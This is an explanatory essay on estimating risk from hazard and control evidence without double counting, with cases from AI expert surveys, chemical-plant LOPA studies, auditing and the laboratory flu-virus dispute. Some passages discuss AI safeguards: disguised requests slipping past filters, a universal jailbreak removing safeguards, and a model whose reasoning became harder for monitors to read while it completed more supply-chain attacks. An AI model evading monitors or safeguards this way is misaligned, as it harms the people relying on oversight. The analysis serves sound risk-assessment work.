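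When a forecast specifies only how capable a technology becomes, forecasters can still assume that controls will change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe on that scale. Their figures for rapid progress therefore already account for laws that do not exist yet, and an analyst who lowered those figures to allow for future regulation would count it twice.

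Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, varied the controls instead, using two scenarios. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts, in three rounds, about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new AI-specific measures. In the other, they adopt what MIT Sloan describes as cost-effective, reasonable interventions.

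Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With the added measures, only five stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%. The business-as-usual scenario is a good example of a stated baseline. It keeps today's controls and excludes only future ones, so its figures do not estimate the hazard without controls.

Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. They caution that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. They also report averages, which a few very worried experts can raise sharply. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 20%, the average is 2.1% and the median is 0.1%. The comparison between the scenarios is more informative than either set of figures. The five risks that stayed above 10%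 include dangerous AI capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

### How the public responds to near misses and precautions

Members of the public rarely give separate figures for hazard and control, but experiments show in which direction news shifts their judgments. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), had people judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Every version of the story described the same decisions by the manager but a different outcome. People rated the manager about as highly when only luck had saved the mission as when the mission had succeeded without a near miss, and lower when it had failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to drive a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather.

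An escape that depended on luck is evidence that the danger is real, but not that anything will stop it next time. The way a near miss is described seems to affect how cautious people become. In later work with Matthew Cronin on hurricanes, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more cautious if the account emphasized how close the damage had come, while an account that simply described an escape tended to make them less cautious.

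Precautions meant to reassure the public can instead increase concern. Scientists cannot rule out that the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts harm health, and some authorities have considered precautions such as stricter exposure limits and special protection for sensitive areas, partly to calm public fears. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, reported two experiments in which telling people about such precautions tended to make them more concerned.

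The same group repeated the finding the following year in *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006), a survey of 639 people at two Swiss universities. The survey also found that the precautions did not improve trust in public health protection. University samples may not represent the wider public, but a later meta-analysis of studies on precautionary advice also found that such advice raises the perceived risk of both phones and masts. In another experiment, neither making the advice more consistent nor explaining how well the precautions work reduced concern.

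This response need not be irrational. A precaution lowers exposure, but it is also some evidence of what the authorities believe about the hazard. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that masts are harmful. They expect the government to impose stricter limits 80% of the time if masts are harmful and 20% of the time if they are not. On hearing of the new limits, they should raise the 10% to about 31%. Even if the limits halve any harm, this person should now expect about one and a half times as much harm as they previously expected from masts without limits. If the government had promised to impose the limits whatever the evidence, the news would not change their estimate of the chance that masts are harmful, and the expected harm would halve.

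In most of these experiments, participants rated only how risky phones or masts seemed overall. A participant who answers "more risky than I thought" may think that the fields are more dangerous, that the precautions do not work, or both. Asking people to rate the risk both with and without the precautions would help distinguish these beliefs, much as the epidemic forecasters gave separate figures with and without safeguards. Researchers have begun to try this for mobile phones but have not yet shown that these ratings measure what they are meant to.

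Bad news also tends to affect trust more than good news does. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic had 103 students rate how much each of 45 imaginary news items about a local nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Items that lowered trust had much stronger effects than items that raised it. The only reassuring item with a substantial effect was a board of local people with the legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic suggested that failures are more visible than days when everything works, and that people find sources of bad news more credible.

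The students rated how they thought they would react to invented news, and they might react differently to a real event. The evidence also justifies some of the imbalance, because after a long run of successes, one more success hardly changes the upper bound on q, while a single failure raises it by more than half.

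## Combining the two kinds of evidence without double counting

The formula R = h × q × c uses one number, q, for all the controls together. Most dangerous technologies have several controls, and the evidence about each tends to come from a different test or set of records. An assessor who multiplies the resulting figures without checking what each one already includes can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

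A safer method is to follow a demand through the controls in order. With two controls, the accident rate is

h × P(first control fails | demand) × P(second control fails | demand, and the first has failed)

The vertical bar means "given". If a tank reaches a dangerous level ten times a year and the alarm fails to prevent trouble one time in ten, the automatic valve is needed once a year. If the valve then fails in one of every five such cases, there is an accident every five years. Each probability applies only to the cases that earlier controls did not stop.

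An assessor who wants to use this chain has to follow three rules:

1. Measure the demand rate upstream of every control that gets credit later.
2. Credit each control once.
3. Estimate each control's chance of failure given that the earlier ones have failed.

If the tank's records list only the incidents that the alarm failed to stop, they show one demand a year instead of ten. An assessor who then multiplies by the alarm's failure rate counts the alarm twice and gets one accident in 50 years, a tenth of the true rate. Measuring demands upstream of the alarm avoids this error. The error is larger for better controls, because counting a control twice understates the risk by a factor of two if it fails half the time and by a factor of 1,000 if it fails once in 1,000 demands. Records of laboratory infections have the same problem, which matters in the dispute over laboratory-made flu viruses.

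A control can also get credit twice if it appears under two names. The operator who watches the tank might be one reason for a low estimate of h, and then appear again as a protective measure called "operator response". Assessors can help prevent this by listing, next to each number, the controls that have already affected it. Some controls do have two separate effects. Guards deter some burglars and catch others, so they can lower both h and q, as long as the assessor measures the catch rate among burglars who were not deterred.

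The rule about earlier failures is the hardest to follow, because engineers usually test each control on its own. A test might show that the valve fails once in 100 ordinary demands. Calculating the chain's failure probability requires the valve's failure rate when the alarm has already failed, and the demands in those cases may not be ordinary.

### Controls that fail together

Suppose that a plant has two cooling pumps, each of which fails one time in 100, and that either is enough. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But a flood or a bad batch of parts could stop both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Let q be the failure probability of each pump, and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that stops both. Then

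P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If β is 0.1, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. The shared cause accounts for over 90% of that. If the first pump has failed, the chance that the second has failed too is about 11%, rather than the 1% we would estimate from testing the second pump alone.

A third pump of the same kind would hardly help. If all three failed independently, the chance of losing all cooling would fall to one in a million, but a cause that stops all three would keep it at about 1 in 1,000. A crude backup in another building that fails one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, would reduce the original 1 in 900 to about 1 in 9,000. An assessor with limited time may therefore learn more from asking what the pumps have in common (room, power supply, maintenance crew) than from testing either pump again.

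Controls with no shared parts can also fail together, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose two filters screen 100 harmful requests to an AI model, of which 90 are crude and ten are skilfully disguised. Each filter misses one of the crude requests and nine of the disguised ones, so each has a failure rate of 10%. About eight requests get past both filters, because both miss most of the disguised ones. Multiplying the two failure rates would give an estimate of only one. Testers can avoid this error by running the second filter only on requests that have got past the first.

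### The auditors' formula

Auditors use a chain with three terms:

AR = IR × CR × DR

AR is audit risk, the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a serious misstatement. IR and CR are inherent risk and control risk. DR is detection risk, the chance that the auditor's own tests, which are in effect the last control, miss a serious misstatement.

The auditor cannot change inherent risk or control risk, so the usual procedure is to choose a target for audit risk (AR) and solve for detection risk. If inherent risk is 40%, control risk is 50% and the target is 5%, then detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5), or 25%. Under the PCAOB's rules, a higher risk of misstatement requires a lower detection risk, which the auditor achieves by changing the type, timing and amount of testing.

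Double counting would cause the auditor to do too little of this work. If the auditor assumes ordinary checks when rating inherent risk, and so records 20% instead of 40%, the formula allows a detection risk of 50%. The true audit risk is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, twice the target.

PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 8* guards against double counting by requiring different evidence for inherent risk and control risk. The auditor assesses inherent risk from the characteristics of the accounts and from general risk assessment procedures. The auditor can assess control risk below the maximum only after testing the company's controls, however good they look on paper.

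An older American version of the formula in effect set inherent risk at 1 instead of estimating it, because it is hard and potentially costly to quantify how many errors would occur without controls. This makes double counting in that term impossible, but it also overstates the risk, so auditors do more testing than they need to.

The formula still depends on estimating detection risk given that the company's checks have failed. An auditor will often easily find a clerk's typing error that those checks miss, but probably won't easily find a fraud that managers have hidden from their own staff. The auditor's average success rate would be a poor guide to the chance of catching such a fraud.

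### Layer of protection analysis

In chemical plants, the equivalent method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). A team picks one hazardous event, such as a vessel bursting, and lists everything that could cause it. For each cause, the team multiplies the yearly frequency by the failure probability of each protection layer, then by "conditional modifiers", such as the chance that a leak ignites or that someone is nearby. The total across all causes is the estimated accident rate.

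King (2015), in *LOPA*, gives this example, in which the safety trip is an automatic shutdown:

| Cause | Times a year | Layer 1 fails | Layer 2 fails | Safety trip fails | Modifier | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| Total | | | | | | 0.00045 |

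The total is about one accident in 2,200 years. Teams can also start from a target accident rate and calculate how reliable the safety trip needs to be. If the company's target were one accident in 10,000 years, the trip in this example could fail no more than about once in 90 demands.

King, a consultant in hazard and reliability, thinks people misuse the method because its arithmetic is simple. One team counted two trips as separate protections against a runaway reaction, although both relied on the same temperature sensors. Another took leak and rupture frequencies from a different kind of risk study and listed them as initiating causes. Those frequencies must already have reflected some protection, though not necessarily that plant's.

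Even a modifier can depend on the cause. In one study, a team used working hours to estimate a 27% chance that people would be in the building. This was reasonable for a control fault during normal running. But the team used the same figure for a valve left open after maintenance, which would cause trouble at start-up, when staff have to be there, so the chance should have been close to 100%.

### What reviewers found after Buncefield

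At Buncefield, a petrol tank was overfilled for about 26 minutes before the vapour ignited and exploded. British companies with similar tanks then used layer of protection analysis to decide what overfill protection they needed, and the regulator asked the Health and Safety Laboratory to check a sample of their studies. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) reviewed 15 of them and discussed seven in detail in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*.

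They wrote that many of the studies failed to show that the protection layers were independent. They did not say how many, but their comments on the seven studies are specific enough for a reader to count them.

| Company | What the protection layers shared | What appeared in both a cause and a layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | | Operator watching the transfer (suspected) |
| B | Control computer | Tank gauge |
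| C | Control computer | |
| D | Operator | Operator watching the transfer (suspected) |
| E | Operator | |
| F | | Tank gauge |
| G | Several components | Tank gauge and its operator |

Five of the seven studies had layers that depended on the same equipment or person, and five had the same item in both a cause and a layer. Every study had at least one of these problems. The second count may be too high, because it includes two cases that are only suspected, and the review's summary mentions just one study that counted the gauging system twice. Chambers and colleagues also took the studies at face value, without visiting the sites, and warned that some of their comments might be wrong.

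The effect on the results varied. Company G estimated that all causes together would start an overfill 0.95 times a year, and that failures of the tank gauging system accounted for 0.5 of those. It credited the same system's alarm with preventing seven overfills in ten. When the gauging system has failed, its alarm will almost certainly fail too, so the alarm's failure probability for that cause should be about 1 instead of 0.3. With the company's other figures unchanged, this correction more than doubles the frequency of overfills that get past every layer, from about 0.048 to 0.107 a year. At company A, the suspected double credit affected only one minor cause, and removing it would raise the combined frequency of all the causes of an ethanol overfill by about 5%.

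Some studies also counted luck twice, using low staffing both as a reason nobody would be near the tank and as a reason an explosion would be unlikely to kill anyone.

These mistakes did not always lead to bad decisions. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended new or better safety systems anyway, mostly to close the tank's inlet valve automatically. Three studies, including company A's, concluded that the existing protection met the target, and an error could have mattered more in those.

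The regulator published new guidance in 2009 and asked for studies from the 50 British sites with tanks of this kind. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application*, reported that some studies now gave better supporting evidence but problems with dependence persisted. They gave no counts, so readers cannot tell whether these problems had become rarer.

In one of Chambers and Pearson's examples, an operator read the tank gauge and a second operator checked the reading by dipping the tank. The study gave each operator an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But people who work together may rely on each other. If the second operator missed half of the first one's errors, the combined rate would be 1 in 2,000, or 500 times higher. Chambers and Pearson also warned that past records of human error already reflect the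 precautions in place at the time, so an analyst who reduces such a figure to allow for those precautions counts them twice. They suggested adding the words "given that" to every factor, so that the chance of a death becomes the chance of a death given that someone is in the area when a large vapour cloud explodes.

### When strict rules overstate the risk

Analysts often avoid double counting by giving no credit to a protection layer that shares anything with the initiating cause. Beedle (2020) argues in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* that this can greatly overstate a risk. In his example, a pressure vessel can overfill if its level controller fails, and a separate pressure controller can release the pressure. Both controllers run on the same computer system, so a strict analyst would give the pressure controller no credit. Beedle argues that if the two use separate circuit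 cards, a computer fault that disabled both but left the rest of the plant running would be extremely unlikely.

His example gave an estimate of one death in 100,000 years under strict independence, with no credit for conditional modifiers. Relaxing both assumptions lowered the estimate to one in 4 million years. More optimistic figures for equipment and human error lowered it to one in 400 million years, a factor of 4,000 below the first estimate.

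The conditional chain gives a control partial credit. If a tenth of the level controller's failures also disabled the pressure controller, and the pressure controller otherwise failed one time in ten, its chance of failure after a level fault would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. That is much closer to the 10% that independence implies than to the 100% that the strict reading assumes. Shared causes raise a mediocre control's chance of failure by a smaller factor than an excellent one's, because the mediocre control already fails often for other reasons. Here the chance nearly doubles, while the same fraction of shared failures made the second cooling pump's chance of failure 11 times higher.

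Beedle does not want to change the rules, and he warns against assuming that every study has a hidden safety margin. He is concerned that exaggerating one risk diverts money from others. A company that ignores that an area is usually empty might spend its budget there instead of on a fired heater that an operator stands beside at every start-up.

### When hazard and control change together

All of these calculations assume that the controls do not affect the demand rate. That is reasonable for floods and broken gauges but often wrong for people. Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, criticised a formula that American officials used to decide which sites to protect. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Cox objected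 that intelligent attackers choose their targets partly by how weak the defences are, so the threat depends on the vulnerability.

Two hypothetical sites face one attack a year between them, and each is equally likely to be the target. An attack succeeds 40% of the time, and a successful attack kills 100 people, so the expected loss is 40 lives a year. The government strengthens one site until attacks there succeed only 10% of the time. If both sites were still equally likely to be attacked, the expected loss would fall to 25. But attackers who notice the change will all go to the other site, and the expected loss will still be 40. Cox recommended predicting how attackers would respond to each possible defence before choosing one.

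Safeguards on AI models may have a similar problem. In FAR.AI's tests, some developers' safeguards were far easier to defeat than others. Someone looking for help with a crime could use whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards, so when one developer improves its safeguards, misuse of its own model may fall by more than misuse overall. Cox's objection is weaker when attackers cannot tell which defences are good, or when only one model can do what they need.

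A single technical advance can both raise the hazard and weaken a control. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's reasoning as it works, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Astra also completed supply-chain attacks 4.6 times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a monitor missed one in ten of the older model's attacks and two in ten of Astra's. The number of undetected attacks would then rise by a factor of about nine. An assessor who combined the new hazard test with last year's monitoring results would estimate a factor of only 4.6, so both measurements should come from the same version of the model. Monitors that watch a model's actions instead of its reasoning may be unaffected.

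### A model of how much an AI assistant adds

Clymer and colleagues combine hazard and control evidence by putting both in units of time. Their "uplift model" estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds through one type of misuse by novices. It needs two curves. A "time-cost" curve, p(t), gives the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time t on the project. A "willingness to pay" curve, f(t), describes how much time novices are prepared to spend. If there are a attempts a year and each success causes damage D, the expected damage is

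R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across all the novices, whatever time they put in. The uplift is the difference between R in a world with the safeguarded assistant and R in a world without the assistant.

Experts estimate the success curve without the assistant, and use dangerous-capability tests to estimate the curve with the pre-mitigation version. The safeguard evaluation measures how long it takes to get a given number of harmful requests answered, and that delay shifts the pre-mitigation curve to the right. If a novice could reach a 10% chance of success in six months with the pre-mitigation version, and would need six more months to get around the safeguards, the curve with safeguards reaches 10% at 12 months.

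In this invented example, 100 novices make an attempt each year, and every month of work with the assistant requires another month of evading safeguards.

| Time the novice will spend | Novices a year | Success without the assistant | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 70 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 6 months | 20 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
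| Expected successes a year | | 0.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

A novice who will spend six months gets only three months of useful work from the safeguarded assistant, so the 2% in that row is the three-month figure from the column without safeguards. With safeguards, the assistant adds 1.4 − 0.7, or 0.7 successes a year. Without them it would add 4.7, so the safeguards remove about 85% of the uplift. Multiplying successes a year by D gives the expected damage a year.

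The paper's equation for the risk without the assistant appears to contain a misprint. It uses the success curve for the pre-mitigation assistant, but the definitions call for the curve with no assistant. In the example, the printed equation would give an uplift of 1.4 − 5.4, or −4. Safeguards can only slow novices down, so a calculation based on this equation could never show that a safeguarded assistant adds risk.

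The model follows the three rules fairly well. The capability tests are run on a version without safeguards, and the safeguards enter only once, as a delay. Clymer and colleagues treat protections outside the assistant, such as measures that make society more resilient, as lowering either the damage from a success or the chance of success, with or without AI help. These measures do not add to the time it takes to evade the assistant's safeguards, so an analyst should not also count them in the delay.

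The model makes six assumptions:

- Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the project.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model.
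- They aim for a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false but say an analyst can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed looks the most doubtful, because an easier project may attract more people. If the safeguarded assistant in the example attracted another 100 novices with the same patience, expected successes would double to 2.8 a year and the uplift would triple to 2.1. The assumption about requests could also understate the risk, since a novice who finds evasion slow might ask only the most useful questions.

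Independence fails if one novice publishes a universal jailbreak. This would remove the delay for everyone and raise the expected number of successes in the example from 1.4 to 5.4 a year. Clymer and colleagues examine this case separately by simulating a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their illustrative inputs, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level because novices need time to finish their projects. A developer that responded within a month would therefore act in time.

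They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and caution that choosing the pessimistic value for every input could lead to false alarms. The model may be most useful for showing which inputs matter most. It is also hard to apply to harms that take only a few requests, because the damage could be done before the developer noticed that the safeguards had failed.

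## The dispute over the risk of laboratory-made flu viruses

In 2014 and 2015, scientists on opposite sides of the dispute used the same American accident record to estimate how often a laboratory-made flu virus would escape and spread. Their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. Both sides published every step of their calculations, so readers can see why the estimates differ.

H5N1 is a bird flu that often kills the people it infects but does not spread easily between them. The virologist Ron Fouchier and his group at Erasmus MC, a hospital and research centre in Rotterdam, altered it until it spread between ferrets through the air. They wanted to learn which mutations might let the natural virus start a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for work likely to make flu viruses or two groups of coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals,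 and planned a formal risk assessment.

### The estimate from the accident record

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered an illustrative calculation. They used accident reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from laboratories handling "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most closely. From 2004 to 2010, four people caught infections in biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest of four levels of containment. The record covered 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives

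4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.2% per laboratory-year

The total of 2,044 also included level 2 and level 4 laboratories, because no separate figure for level 3 was public. So Lipsitch and Inglesby called 0.2% a minimum.

They then needed to know the chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic that nobody could contain. A simulation put this at about 10 to 20%, and simpler models gave 5 to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by the wider range gives 0.01% to 0.12% per laboratory-year, or one pandemic in roughly 800 to 10,000 years of work at one laboratory.

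To estimate the consequences, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38% of about seven billion people and kill 1 to 60% of those infected. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their lowest inputs give 17 million, so the 2 million is probably a slip. Their final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year is consistent with the 17 million.

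The laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded a much higher infection rate, with three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. At that rate, ten full-time workers would be expected to have one infection every ten years, which is 50 times the rate from the CDC record. The difference may be partly due to older practices and partly because many people with access to a laboratory spend little time there.

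Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that their estimate might be too high for flu research, because most of it takes place in laboratories with extra precautions and staff may receive vaccines and antiviral drugs. They did not quantify these adjustments.

### Fouchier's calculation

In January 2015, Fouchier objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that the estimate ignored the precautions in his laboratory. Ordinary level 3 laboratories use open-fronted cabinets and rely on airflow to keep the virus in. His staff work through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, which are kept at low pressure so that any leak draws air inward. They work in pairs when handling animals, wear masks and receive a vaccine against the virus they study.

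None of the infections in the CDC record involved a virus. Fouchier therefore set the rate of viral infection at less than one per 70,000 person-years, the total for everyone with access to the laboratories, and then reduced that rate in steps.

| Step | Multiply by | Infections per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Better facilities and practices | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
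| Vaccination, 65% effective | 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure, 80% effective | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Ten people had access to his laboratory, so he expected less than one infection in a million years. He then also reduced his critics' range for the chance of onward spread.

| Step | Divide by | Chance that an infection spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Range used by his critics | | 0.05 to 0.6 |
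| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻³ |
| Quarantine | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The quarantine factor came from counting contacts. An adult ordinarily meets about 100 people in five days, while a quarantined worker would meet at most one person, their partner.

Using the higher end of the range, the combined rate is

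10 people × 10⁻⁷ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year

or one infection with onward spread in 33 billion years. The lower end gives one in 400 billion years. Fouchier called the risk negligible and his estimates conservative.

### The reply

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, published on the same day, first pointed out that Fouchier had set the upper limit on the infection rate at 1/n instead of 3/n. Over 2,044 laboratory-years, 3/n is 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% he wanted to replace. The true bound is higher, because Fouchier excluded bacterial infections but included laboratories that study bacteria in the total. If only a quarter of the laboratory-years involved viruses, the bound would be 0.6%.

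They also objected to counting people with permission to enter, since some rarely do. The absence of reported viral infections in the United States did not mean that none happened. High-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan had all had accidental infections, and under-reporting was common.

Their most important objection in principle was to lowering the infection rate to account for the vaccine and the drugs. For many of the pathogens in the record, laboratories already vaccinate staff and promptly treat anyone who may have been exposed. The reported infections are largely the ones these measures failed to stop, so lowering the rate again "double-counts the protective benefits of those vaccines and drugs".

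Despite this objection, Fouchier could still lower his risk estimate somewhat for vaccination, because the record covers a mixture of pathogens. If half the workers in the record had a vaccine that was 65% effective, vaccinating everyone would cut the infection rate by about half, rather than the 65% that Fouchier subtracted. His staff also had unusually strong protection, with antibody levels averaging 987 on a scale where 40 normally counts as protective against seasonal flu. But to lower the estimate for that reason, he would need to know how well protected the workers in the record were.

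Several of his other controls depend on somebody noticing the exposure. A worker who does not know a glove has leaked will not take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review that found no identifiable direct cause for most laboratory infections. They also pointed to three CDC incidents in 2014 in which staff moved dangerous material out of level 3 containment because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. A mistake like these with a ferret-adapted virus could defeat nearly every control in Fouchier's tables, because the people who received the virus might have no sealed cabinet, no vaccine and no reason to isolate themselves.

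Finally, some of the factors were not based on measurements. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factors of ten for better facilities and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. For reduced shedding, they estimated a factor of 5 to 8 instead of 100, and only if the worker was treated quickly and the virus was susceptible to both the drug and the vaccine. Clinical data suggested that the drug makes patients about five times less infectious, and their best guess for a well-matched vaccine was a factor of 1.7.

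They were just as critical of the factor of two for lower transmissibility. The experiments had used ferrets because ferrets are a guide to human transmission, and Fouchier had earlier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Discounting the risk because ferrets differ from people would also mean discounting the benefits of the research. If only one ferret-adapted strain in four were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall to a quarter, but three in four warnings based on such strains would be false alarms. Still, a factor of two is modest, and Buhnerkempe and colleagues found that flu usually infects a larger share of exposed ferrets than of exposed people.

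### Recalculating with credit for the sealed cabinets

The sealed cabinets are the strongest part of Fouchier's case. The base rate comes mostly from laboratories without them, so lowering the risk estimate to account for them does not count the same protection twice. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should take some account of such enhancements, but left impartial assessors to decide how much.

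Fouchier's factor of ten is a reasonable upper limit for this credit. It also covered training and protective equipment, which ordinary level 3 laboratories have too. For a lower limit, suppose that half of all infections bypass the cabinets, for example because someone carries out a mislabelled sample. Even perfect cabinets would then only halve the rate. With the original 0.2% and the original range for onward spread, the results are:

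- With the full factor of ten and a 5% chance of spread, 0.002 ÷ 10 × 0.05 = 1 in 100,000 per laboratory-year.
- With a factor of two and a 60% chance of spread, 0.002 ÷ 2 × 0.6 = about 1 in 1,700 per laboratory-year.

This range doesn't account for quarantine, which should help whenever a worker reports an exposure. If nine in ten infections were detected in time and quarantine then always worked, both ends of the range would fall by a factor of ten. The lower end would then be one in a million, still about 33,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate.

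The gap between the two original estimates can be divided in the same way, given an assumption about how often an infection goes unnoticed until it has spread. If this happens one time in ten, reduced shedding and quarantine together cut the risk by a factor of about 10, not 10,000, even if each works as well as Fouchier claimed in the other nine cases. The difference, a factor of 1,000, comes from assuming that the two controls never fail together.

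| Source of the gap | Steps in Fouchier's calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of base rate | Fewer than one infection instead of four (4), and ten staff instead of an average of 34 (3.4) | 14 |
| Double counting | Vaccination (2.9) and antiviral drugs (5) | 14 |
| Assumed independence | Shedding and quarantine credited even when nobody notices the infection | 1,000 |
| Factors without firm data | The rest of the credit for shedding and quarantine (10), facilities (10) and transmissibility (2) | 200 |
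| Total | | About 40 million |

If only one infection in 100 went unnoticed, the assumption that controls fail independently would account for a factor of about 100, and the reductions without firm data for a factor of about 2,000. Some of those reductions are justified, including part of the credit for facilities. Double counting contributes a factor of 14 in either case. Correcting it alone would change Fouchier's estimate from one escape in 33 billion years to one in about 2.3 billion, and nobody would treat those two estimates differently. Double counting is the clearest mistake, but the assumption of independent failures probably did far more to lower the result.

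Lipsitch and Inglesby also warned that when a calculated probability is very small, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be larger than the probability itself. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's method is unsound and that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, more than 300 times his highest figure.

### Klotz's comment and Fouchier's answer

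The risk from a field of research is also greater than the risk from a single laboratory. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had already calculated that if each laboratory had a 0.2% risk of an infection per year, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% risk of at least one.

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, applied the same reasoning to Fouchier's figures. If each laboratory has a probability P of an infection each year, the probability of at least one among n laboratories in y years is

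E = 1 − (1 − P)^(ny)

| Infections per laboratory-year | One laboratory, ten years | Thirty laboratories, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, from the CDC record | 2% | 45% |
| 0.02%, Klotz's guess for enhanced laboratories | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 1 in a million, Fouchier | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Klotz found even the 0.03% figure worrying. Combined with a 10% chance of onward spread and 140 million deaths in a pandemic, it implies 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers with that many expected deaths.

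Klotz also asked what "once in a million years" means. Putting a million years into the formula gives E = 63%, so the phrase means that an infection is somewhat more likely than not over that period.

Fouchier responded in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*. He said that 30 laboratories was far too many, since just over a handful did this work, all with rigorous precautions. He misread the million-year example as an assumption that his experiments would last that long, and said he hoped to finish sooner. He also called the figure of 140 million deaths apocalyptic and at odds with past flu pandemics.

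Fouchier's stronger objection was that Klotz had used a 10% chance of onward spread without explaining why Fouchier's figure of about 1 in 100,000 was wrong. Using Fouchier's figure reduces Klotz's estimate of 4,200 expected deaths to less than one. Klotz had accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument, so nearly all of this difference comes from their assumptions about shedding and quarantine. Klotz had in effect assumed that nobody would notice an infection, while Fouchier had assumed that staff would always catch it in time.

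Fouchier conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed further analysis. He also agreed that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, such as the H7 group, and that this raised the risk modestly. Finally, he accepted that biosafety measures could not prevent someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory, although his facility had security measures against this.

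### What the government's assessment could measure

The US National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to do the risk assessment that accompanied the funding pause. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the government asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but the firm could provide only a relative measure because too much data was missing.

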